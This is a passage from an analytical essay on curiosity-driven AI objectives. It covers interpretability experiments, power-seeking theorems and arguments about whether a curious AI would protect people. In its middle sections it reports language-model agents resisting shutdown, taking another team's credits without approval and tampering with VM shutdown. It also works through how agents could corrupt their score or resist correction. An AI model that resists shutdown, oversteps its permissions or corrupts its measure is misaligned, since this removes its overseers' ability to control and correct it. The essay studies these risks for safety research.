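Lehman and Stanley also tested several other explanations for the bred networks' advantage. The bred networks are compact, but networks trained by gradient descent forgot more even with the same layout or fewer weights. Adding spare neurons to a bred network made it forget more, presumably because retraining filled them with new, unconnected features. The four changes came from adjusting weights in the bred networks, which might have favoured those networks, so the researchers used an image-editing model to generate two new changes for the skull. The bred network kept its advantage on both, although the advantage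 took between 26 and 67 cycles to appear when measured pixel by pixel.

### People, growth or wiring

Picbreeder's networks differ from the trained ones in several ways besides lacking a target. People chose the images, and people like symmetry. The networks also started small, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT added neurons and connections over many generations. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, so later features could build on it. Any of these differences might explain the result, and none of them is a self-directed criterion, because Picbreeder's software did not score the images.

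An older experiment separates the effect of growing networks step by step from the effect of having no target. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, 2011) describes using NEAT to re-evolve Picbreeder images, with each candidate scored by how closely it matched the original. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that growing a network step by step does not keep it tidy if every step has to bring it closer to a fixed image. But a larger network is not necessarily more tangled, so the evidence is indirect.

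For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the people choosing images with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. This is the closest existing test of whether a machine's judgement of interest can replace a person's. One run produced a rough skull, and the researchers changed the weights of the network that generated it one at a time. The image changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, unlike the skull from gradient descent. But they found no weight that neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye.

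This result falls between the other two and is hard to interpret. It is based on one image of a skull, cruder than the original, and Earle and colleagues point out that evolution might explain the smoothness regardless of who selects the images. The models also had a goal of sorts, since they were instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects.

The models explored less widely than people did. They often published dozens of near-copies of one image, such as a soda can seen from above. Giving them 1,000 different personalities raised one measure of variety slightly above the human level, but 10 to 20% of the images in those archives were noisy grey patterns. Earle and colleagues suspect that these images exploit faults in a model's perception, as adversarial attacks do, in which case the measure overstated the variety.

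Wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomized its weights and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, some of its neurons developed symmetric patterns. They then started from a dense network. Whenever two neurons in a layer computed nearly the same pattern, they deleted one and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard ways of removing weights did not have this effect at the same network size, so sparseness alone is not enough. The number of layers also had to be right, and the best number differed from image to image.

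Do and colleagues score a network by the share of its weights that can change without stopping a vision-language model from recognizing the object. This is a doubtful measure of whether the network has understandable parts, because a weight with no visible effect counts toward the score just as a weight that opens a skull's mouth does.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that tidy networks need an open-ended search. Its co-authors include Lehman and Stanley, who had helped to suggest that idea. The researchers trained one network to draw the butterfly and a second to compress the first one's internal patterns. The first network was also trained to keep those patterns easy to compress. With this extra pressure, gradient descent produced visibly more regular patterns, although the target never changed.

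The method also had a measurable benefit when Sheppard and colleagues trained a network to divide numbers modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. In a typical run without the extra pressure, the network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but could not solve new problems until about step 79,000. The fastest version with the pressure typically needed about a twelfth as many steps to solve new problems.

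The pressure for compressible patterns seems to be what Flint thought training would need to stay near well-organized networks. It scores how the network is built, not what the network works on, so it is not a self-directed criterion in the usual sense. That may be an advantage for safety, since an engineer could make a network tidier without letting a system choose its own projects.

However, compression alone may not make results understandable. Kumar and colleagues argue that the shortest description of a skull need not have a separate part for the jaw, because nothing in a single still image requires one, but people need that separation if they want to open the mouth.

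The small scale of all these experiments is a harder problem to overcome. A Picbreeder network draws one image, and a researcher can see everything it does at a glance. Kumar and colleagues extend their argument to language models mostly by analogy. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, as if it had separate procedures for each kind of object. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The procedures might have merged, or training might just have covered more cases, and researchers cannot tell which from the answers alone. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three different images, the clear structure disappeared, which is a bad sign for larger systems.

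### Readable programs from a fixed target

Some systems that pursue a fixed target return results that people can read. One example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A language model writes many versions of a short program, an automatic evaluator scores each one, and the best versions go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on.

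In one problem, FunSearch had to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It searched for a function that rates each point, rather than for the points directly, and a fixed program then added points in order of their rating. The best function produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the winning programs, noticed a symmetry in the solution that they had not known about, and used it to narrow the search and find a better result.

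AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, can revise much longer programs. One of these programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that Google preferred this program to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve select programs by score, without measuring curiosity or interest. Much of the readability therefore comes from the use of code, which has named variables and separate steps, and from the language model, which learned from human programmers and tends to write as they do. But the search does not produce an explanation of why a program works, so the researchers who spotted the symmetry had to work it out from the code.

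Code can also be hard to read if a system's reward encourages that. *Absolute Zero*'s proposer also wrote its tasks in Python, but it was rewarded for stumping a solver, and its programs were often needlessly convoluted. In Picbreeder, both kinds of network used the same medium, but only one kind was tidy. A readable medium makes understanding possible, but the process that produces an artifact can still make it hard to understand.

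A result can also be correct and still teach people little. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the aim of his field is human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of it. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. The first proof relied on a massive computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, but that they wanted a proof they could understand. A computer-checked proof gives people good reason to believe a theorem, but it may not give them an idea they can use on the next problem. Similarly, the trained network draws a perfect skull but has no part that a person could use to open its mouth.

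### Designing a controlled test

The Picbreeder experiments are hard to compare because they changed several things at once:

| Experiment | What guided the changes | Did the network grow? | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Picbreeder | People's choices | Yes | Symmetry and separate features |
| Woolley and Stanley | Closeness to a target image | Yes | More neurons and connections |
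| Kumar and colleagues | Closeness to a target image | No | Irregular patchwork |
| Earle and colleagues | A model's choices | Yes | Smooth changes, but no separate mouth or eyes |
| Sheppard and colleagues | Closeness to a target image, plus compressible patterns | No | More regular patterns |

None of these experiments had people choose among networks of a fixed size, and none selected networks by learning progress, information gain or compression progress. A better test would keep the starting networks, the mutations and the number of candidates the same, and change only the rule for selecting the next parents. The rules could include closeness to a target, novelty, compression progress, a language model's judgement, a person's judgement and random choice. Random choice would show how much order comes from growth alone. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with networks that do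 not grow, and again with short programs in place of networks.

The choice of images may favour the open-ended search. An open-ended search cannot aim at a particular image, so researchers have used the images it happened to find as targets for the other methods. Those images are by definition ones that it could reach by small, interesting steps. A fairer test would also compare images that each method found for itself, matched for complexity. Do and colleagues estimate an image's complexity from how far its file compresses, which would be a reasonable place to start. The sample should also be random, and it could be large, since Earle and colleagues worked with records of 9,758 published Picbreeder images.

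The most important change would be to measure understanding directly. People who did not know which rule had produced a network could study it for a fixed time and write a short description of how it works. Others would use only that description to predict what happens when a weight changes, or to alter one feature, such as the mouth, without disturbing the rest. Their success would show whether the description was accurate, and the time they needed would roughly indicate how simple it was. If descriptions of networks selected for compression progress worked no better than descriptions of networks selected at random, the criterion would not have improved human understanding, even if the neurons looked tidy.

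## Instrumental incentives compared

A criterion could pass such a test and still be dangerous, because a system that builds tidy, well-explained tools may have as much reason as any other to keep itself running, collect hardware or tamper with its score. Comparing the criteria on this point requires a stricter definition of an instrumental incentive.

### From the decision to the score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define one with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. D is the agent's decision and U is its score. The agent can have an instrumental incentive to control another variable, X, only if the arrows lead from D to U through X:

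D → X → U

In one example, a program chooses posts to show a user and earns a point for every click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the program may earn more points by changing those opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer raises the program's score.

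The path only shows that an incentive is possible. To check a particular case, suppose X took the value that some decision d would give it, while the agent's decision affected everything else as before. Write U(X_d) for the resulting score. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

This definition excludes variables that affect the score but that the agent cannot influence, such as the user's opinions before the program started. It also excludes side effects that do not affect the score, however harmful they are. The diagrams cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and they are only as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of what affects what.

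An agent that aims to accumulate learning progress has to be running to learn. If it can disable a timer that would switch it off, it can therefore have an instrumental incentive to do so. A program that only ranks experiments and then halts has no such incentive.

### Four kinds of incentive

Four kinds matter most for self-directed criteria:

- *Staying in operation.* An agent that is off learns nothing and influences nothing.
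- *Gaining resources.* Instruments, memory and computing power can all help to raise a score.
- *Corrupting the measure.* The agent alters its inputs, its records or the stored score, so that the number rises without the learning or influence it should represent.
- *Reshaping the world or other people.* The agent leaves the measure alone and changes what it measures, for example by surrounding itself with puzzles that suit it.

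The last two overlap when the judge is a person, because winning that person over also corrupts the measure.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats an older list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of goals that would help almost any agent: self-preservation, keeping its goals intact, improving its own thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that can edit its own code could corrupt its measure by replacing its criterion with a line that always returns the maximum score. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the future by its current criterion. By the standard of learning progress, a future in which the code returns a million and the agent learns nothing is worthless. Keeping its goals intact would therefore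 stop such an agent from corrupting its measure, but it would also make the agent resist correction, like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker.

### When resisting shutdown pays

Suppose an agent can avoid being switched off at a cost of 10 units of reward, and earns nothing while it is off. If it would otherwise earn a steady reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, staying on is worth

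1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Resisting therefore pays, with 90 units to spare. Now suppose that the agent is learning a single subject and its reward halves at every step. Staying on is then worth only

1 + 0.495 + 0.495² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.495) ≈ 2

This agent should accept being switched off. Both agents discount the future at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly the reward runs out.

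The incentive to resist returns if the agent can find new subjects. If it starts a new one every five steps without end, and the value of each begins at 1 and halves as before, staying on is worth about 39. Even six subjects are worth 10.2, just enough to make up for what the agent loses by resisting. A curious agent that can choose its own topics is therefore much closer to the first agent than to the second.

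With a one-step horizon, the agent counts only its next reward, which is at most 1, so it will not give up 10 units of reward to stay on, however many subjects remain. It will still resist shutdown if resisting loses it less than 1 unit and the benefit arrives at once, as it might if the agent only had to ignore a message. A short horizon therefore rules out large sacrifices to prepare for the future more reliably than it rules out disobedience that requires little sacrifice.

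The result also depends on the sign of the reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealized agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the first example would leave the agent's ranking of activities unchanged while it was running, but staying on would be worth −100. In their standard forms, information gain and empowerment are never negative, so an agent never scores worse by staying on. Learning progress can be negative, so an agent that expected only to forget would score higher by stopping. Deliberately making rewards negative is a risky fix because, according to the paper, a suicidal agent is also a hazard.

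### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The shutdown calculation assumes that the engineer knows the reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what to expect from an agent whose reward is unknown, and they mention the exact form of an intrinsic motivation as one thing engineers might not know. They define a state's power as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

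Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best return the agent can achieve from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

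The theorems then compare rearrangements of the same rewards. If a robot must end up forever in one of three places (off, in a workshop or in a library), there are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these places, and being off is best in only two. With 99 places besides being off, being off would be best in one arrangement out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of options contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, because death leads to a single final screen and survival leads to thousands of other outcomes.

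Turner and colleagues' proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Some hold for any discount factor but need symmetries that are rare in practice. The broader ones apply to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the next state, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is no more likely to head for the larger set of options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

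The theorems apply poorly to curiosity because they assign each state a fixed reward, whereas a curious agent gets reward from a textbook only until it has mastered it. An engineer could include the agent's knowledge in the state, but the rewards would then follow a pattern that most rearrangements of them would break. An agent with a finite amount to learn eventually runs out of new material, and if it loses as much reward by forgetting as it gains by relearning, its long-run average reward is zero whether it is on or off. The average-reward theorem therefore gives no reason to expect this agent to resist shutdown. The discounted calculation still gives a reason, as long as enough subjects remain to be learned.

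*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to agents that have learned a goal in training. Several different goals are usually consistent with the same training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

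Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to n places it can keep returning to. If shutdown is best for some goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n places produces a goal for which shutdown is no longer best, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. The new goal fits the training equally well, since the agent never visited these places in training. Each goal for which shutdown is best thus has n counterparts for which it is not, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% with nine places, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

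This requires a high discount factor and rewards that are never negative. It also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that every goal consistent with training is equally likely, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to anything it knows.

### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which he thinks nobody has established. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

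This objection is much weaker against an agent that maximizes a single self-directed criterion. An agent that seeks only learning progress, for example, has no reason to forgo a faster computer except the effort of getting it. The objection is stronger when curiosity is a small addition to a language model that has already learned to take other people into account.

Thorstad also objects that rearranged rewards reveal little about what an actual agent will do. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime over helping an old lady across the road, but it does not follow that the person came close to being a criminal. He is right that counting rearrangements is a poor guide when training shapes the values. But an engineer who chooses a criterion can derive the incentives from its formula instead, as in the shutdown calculation. The remaining uncertainty is whether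 the trained agent pursues the criterion. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that it may not, in which case the calculation could overstate or understate the danger.

His most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either engineers can neutralize dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict behaviour. The second answer fits an agent rewarded for learning progress, since counting a thousand sheep teaches it little more than counting ten. A Dreamland of new, learnable puzzles might well attract a curious agent, but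 running it would still require a computer.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This objection undermines the figure of n/(n + 1), which depends on that assumption. The underlying problem remains, however, because CoinRun shows that agents can carry the wrong lesson into new situations. Thorstad himself finds it reasonable to worry that current training includes too little experience of shutdown requests.

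The working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) objects that the theorems portray agents as able to overpower humanity but unable to understand why they should not. It also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if researchers assume very little about an agent's designers, they can predict only a few common aims: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance.

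Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim in a more general setting. His agents choose among branching sequences of decisions and can have any goals about the final outcomes. He shows that power, in several senses of the word, is useful for most of these goals. But he proves that no ranking of options by power covers every choice, so in many situations we can't predict which option an agent will take by assuming it will seek power. The assumption is more useful for prediction when near-absolute power is within reach.

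### What language-model agents do

Experiments can test whether agents act on such incentives. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. DeepMind researchers then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions.

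In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid this ambiguity by building seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget. It can scale the service down or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts include disabling cost controls to save a training run and tampering with the shutdown of the agent's own virtual machine.

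Each task had eight versions, which differed in whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it was useful, whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake and whether the official route worked. Ten models attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

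Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Describing the stakes as critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the task, which is good evidence that they used it partly because it was useful. Models also tended to try the official route first, doing so in 74 of the 83 cases confirmed by transcript review. In the budget task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

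A follow-up with the Gemini models repeated the blocked version of the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

All these agents were working on assigned tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about curiosity. An agent that chooses its own subjects might be less likely to take a shortcut, since it can study something else when it is blocked on one subject. It might still have a reason to avoid shutdown, which would stop it from studying anything. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on an agent that follows an internal criterion over a long horizon.

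### The criteria side by side

In the table, "proved" means the incentive follows mathematically from stated assumptions, "observed" means the behaviour occurred in a running system, however small, and "argued" covers everything else. Some entries are inferences from a criterion's formula. The table does not show how strong the incentives are. The first row is for comparison.

| Criterion | Staying in operation | Gaining resources | Corrupting the measure | Reshaping the world or people |
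|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal or reward | Proved for most rearrangements of rewards | Observed: took another team's credits | Argued: would use a delusion box | Argued: could change users' opinions |
| Prediction error | Observed: game agents avoided dying | Argued: needs unfamiliar places | Argued: would feed itself random noise | Observed: changed a television's channel |
| Learning progress | Argued: while there is more to learn | Argued: needs new material | Argued: could fail its first test on purpose | Argued: could invent useless things to memorize |
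| Information gain | Argued: while questions remain | Argued: needs instruments | Argued: no use for a delusion box, but could overwrite the score | Argued: could run harmful experiments |
| Compression progress | Argued: while discoveries remain | Argued: needs memory and fast hardware | Argued: could overwrite the score | Argued: could build a source of pseudorandom data |
| Interestingness and novelty | Argued: over long horizons | Argued: needs ways to reach new situations | Observed: a Eurisko heuristic took credit for others' discoveries | Argued: could learn to impress its judges |
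| Empowerment of the agent | Proved: being off gives the lowest score | Observed: used keys in simulations | Argued: could count echoes of its own output | Argued: would seek status and influence |
| Empowerment of people | Argued: might disable its off switch | Argued: could outgrow the people it serves | Argued: could game the list of human goals | Observed: took options from bystanders |

The delusion-box entries are marked "argued" because Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal style, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds a condition to the more hopeful claim about knowledge-seekers: the original, entropy-seeking agent may prefer the real world only if the box cannot generate every observation with equal probability. A box with a true random-number generator would suit that agent very well,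 and should also suit one that seeks prediction errors.

The observed entries for self-directed criteria come from games, grid worlds and one program from the 1980s. They show that these incentives can affect behaviour, but not how often this would happen in a capable system with access to real laboratories or computer networks.

### Why empowerment is different

For a curious agent, control is useful only because it leads to learning:

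decision → control → learning → score

Engineers can try to break this chain by posing a narrow question that the agent soon exhausts, or by not letting it choose the next question. Control then stops affecting the score, even though the agent is still curious.

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment has a shorter chain:

decision → control = score

Empowerment scores control directly, so engineers cannot separate the score from control without replacing the criterion. They can only restrict which kinds of control count. In the clicks example, by contrast, engineers could score predicted clicks and still get a program that found good posts.

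Empowerment also lacks the natural limit that learning has, since a useful key adds to the agent's empowerment for as long as the agent holds it. In the shutdown calculation, the empowered agent is the one with the steady reward. If it has 1 bit of empowerment at every step, staying on is worth 100, and the agent needs no new subjects to maintain that value.

Most of Thorstad's objections do not apply to this agent, because they challenge the step from having some goal to pursuing power, and this agent pursues power directly. His question about degree still applies, since an agent can seek more options for itself without gaining from people having fewer. Whether it would take options from people depends on whether they compete with it for resources or can switch it off.

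Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment is an imperfect measure of control. It depends only on where an agent can end up after a fixed number of steps, not on the states it can pass through on the way. Suppose an agent can reach the same two final states from either of two starting points, but can choose which states it passes through from only one of them. That starting point offers more control, yet both have the same empowerment. Turner and colleagues suggest counting whole paths instead of final states, which would measure control better and give the agent more reason to seek it.

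## The claim that a curious AI would protect people

A curious AI's reasons to gain control would matter less if it also had a strong reason to protect people. Elon Musk has argued since July 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI, that a curious AI would have such a reason. According to Fortune (2023), he said he wanted a "maximally curious" AI because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

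### What Musk and Schmidhuber have said

*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes more of Musk's reasoning. Musk disliked the idea of programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good could easily become the opposite.

Musk has repeated the claim several times since. In November 2025 he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity are the three most important values for AI. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said a curious AI would rather watch humanity carry on, and perhaps prosper, than wipe it out, because extinction would be duller. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". But he thought people were unlikely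 to still be in control in ten years, and said the risk from AI and robots was not zero. His latest statement was in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports, in Chinese, that Musk thought a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to other planets.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed compression progress as a formula for curiosity, has made a related claim for longer, summarized in the headline of The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). According to the programme notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and therefore to protect life, but to be more interested in other AIs and in expanding into space.

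Schmidhuber has also given a different reason not to fear AIs. He told the consulting firm BCG in 2017 that "most beings are mostly interested in those who are similar to themselves". In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says AIs will be fascinated by life at first, then lose interest once they understand it and turn to their own kind. On this account, AIs would have a reason to protect people only while they were still curious about them. After that, people would be safe because AIs were interested in other things.

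### Five premises

Neither man sets out the argument in full. To reach the conclusion that a curious AI would keep people alive and well, it needs five premises:

1. People are interesting to the AI.
2. They stay interesting.
3. The AI has to preserve people in order to study them.
4. Preserving people means treating them well.
5. Nothing else the AI could do with the same resources would interest it more.

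Musk mostly defends the first premise, usually by comparing Earth with Mars, which he calls a bunch of rocks. The other four premises are harder to defend.

### Would people stay interesting?

A curious AI could well find people interesting at first, because they take a long time to understand but, unlike television static, have patterns to learn. However, Alexander points out that the AI might not care about the things people value in themselves. Fingerprints might turn out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans, while food culture could be predicted from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

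A curious AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. A system that seeks learning progress would stop studying people once it had little left to learn about them, just as it stops practising a task it has mastered. Self-improvement would probably make this happen sooner. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) describes a long line of Schmidhuber's own work that combines self-improvement with curiosity.

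The best reply is that societies keep producing new inventions, languages and disputes, so the AI would always have more to learn about people. Its interest would fall to the rate at which people produce surprises it can learn from, but not to zero. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, humanity would be an open-ended system and the AI its observer.

But a vastly more capable observer might find little new in humanity, like the alien who already knew everything about aircraft. Musk himself told Isaacson that people could hardly expect to control digital intelligence if there were a million times as much of it as biological intelligence. An AI on that scale might also be able to predict most of what people do, which would leave it less to be curious about.

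### Does study protect its subject?

An AI that stays interested in people may not need all of them, or any of them. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and run simulations from then on. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens of the game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and study the copies until it lost interest in them.

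Musk has answered that an AI that eliminated humanity would never see how humanity would have developed. This is a serious argument against extinction. A simulation contains only what its builder has already understood or recorded, and without living people the AI could not discover where its simulations were wrong. It also cannot know which questions it will want to ask in a thousand years, and it could never undo the destruction of its only source of answers.

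The same argument gives a curious AI much less reason to protect any particular person. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, what share of a population holds some opinion, and a sample of a million would narrow that margin to about 0.1 points. An AI that wanted to understand cities, markets or languages would need whole communities, but probably not eight billion people.

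A curious AI might not treat the survivors well either. Alexander writes that it might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. The formula for information gain would not rule out such an experiment.

Musk made a remark to Kamath that supports this worry, though his subject was why he thinks boring simulations get switched off. He said Tesla already has plenty of data on driving along a straight road on a sunny day, so it looks for strange cases, such as two cars that nearly collide head-on in bad weather. An AI with the same idea of what is interesting would have little use for ordinary, contented lives.

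A defender of the claim could reply that cruelty would distort what the AI observes. Prisoners and frightened people show how humans behave in captivity and fear, so an AI that wants to know how free societies develop has to leave some societies free. That is a good reason for restraint, but it applies only when the AI is studying free societies. It also gives the AI a reason not to help, because an observer who wants to see what people do by themselves would not intervene in their wars and epidemics.

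Musk's own comparisons suggest this kind of distance. According to a Chinese version of the Isaacson interview in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking a boundary and mostly leaving them alone. When The Economist's interviewer reminded him that he once feared people would become pet Labradors at best, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy.

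### Better uses for the same resources

Musk compares a world that has people with one that does not. But an AI deciding what to do with the Earth would also consider everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Suppose its criterion gives humanity 100 points a year, a lifeless Earth 1 point, and a planet-sized laboratory 150. The AI would prefer humanity to a lifeless Earth, as Musk says, but it would build the laboratory because that scores highest.

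Alexander imagines an AI that takes the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator, or that tires of people after a thousand years and replaces them with intelligent lizards. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects to Musk's hopes for a truth-seeking AI on the similar grounds that happy, healthy, free people are not a very efficient way to produce truths.

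Musk has replied that an AI would gain very little by getting rid of humanity. It could build a few more robots, much like those it already had, but would lose everything it might have learned from people. Diminishing returns strengthen this reply. An AI with a whole solar system to use would start with its best projects, so people would only have to be more interesting than the last, least interesting project. In the example, a second laboratory might be worth just 60 points because it would repeat much of the first one's work. If the AI could build the first laboratory on Mars, it would have no reason to sacrifice humanity for the second.

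But the reply depends on the AI giving up and risking little by keeping people alive. People need a habitable planet, and the Earth may be the most convenient source of materials for an AI that starts there. People could also switch the AI off or build a rival, risks that rocks don't pose.

Human history gives this claim little support. When xAI launched, Dazed (2023) pointed out that people are extremely curious about nature but have still destroyed rainforests and wiped out entire species. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk warned that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them "into a very small habitat". Curiosity may have helped to save the remaining chimpanzees, but it did not save most of their land. People cleared that land for food and money. A purely curious AI would not want either for its own sake, but it could want the land for its instruments.

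### What kind of curiosity the argument needs

"Curious" can refer to several criteria, which support different premises. The answers in the table are inferences from how each criterion works.

| Premise | Learning progress | Novelty | A judge trained on human opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are interesting | Yes, while the AI's predictions about them improve | Yes, if its description of behaviour captures what people do | Very likely |
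| They stay interesting | Only if they keep producing things the AI has yet to learn | Only while they do things unlike anything in its archive | Perhaps, if the ratings don't fall as the AI learns |
| Studying them requires preserving them | Only for what records and simulations can't teach | Only if nothing else supplies new behaviour as easily | Perhaps, if the judge rates real people above copies |
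| Preserving them means treating them well | No | No, since new kinds of suffering also count | No, since people find wars and murders interesting |
| Nothing else is a better use of resources | Depends on what else there is to learn | Unlikely for long, since stranger creatures would score higher | More likely, but the AI could find things the judge overrates |

Musk's intuition fits the human-trained judge best. His view that Mars is boring is a human opinion, and an AI that had learned human opinions would probably rate it the same way. But OMNI's judge rejected tasks too similar to those the agent had mastered, and a judge with information about how well the AI understood people might likewise reject further study of them.

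None of the three criteria supports the premise about treating people well. Treating people well would require an AI that cares about them directly, and Musk told The Economist that developers should try to build one. Such an AI would protect people whether or not it found them interesting, and curiosity might even interfere. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined an AI that hesitates to rescue a man from a fire because it is curious about what people do when they burn.

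### Could anyone build it?

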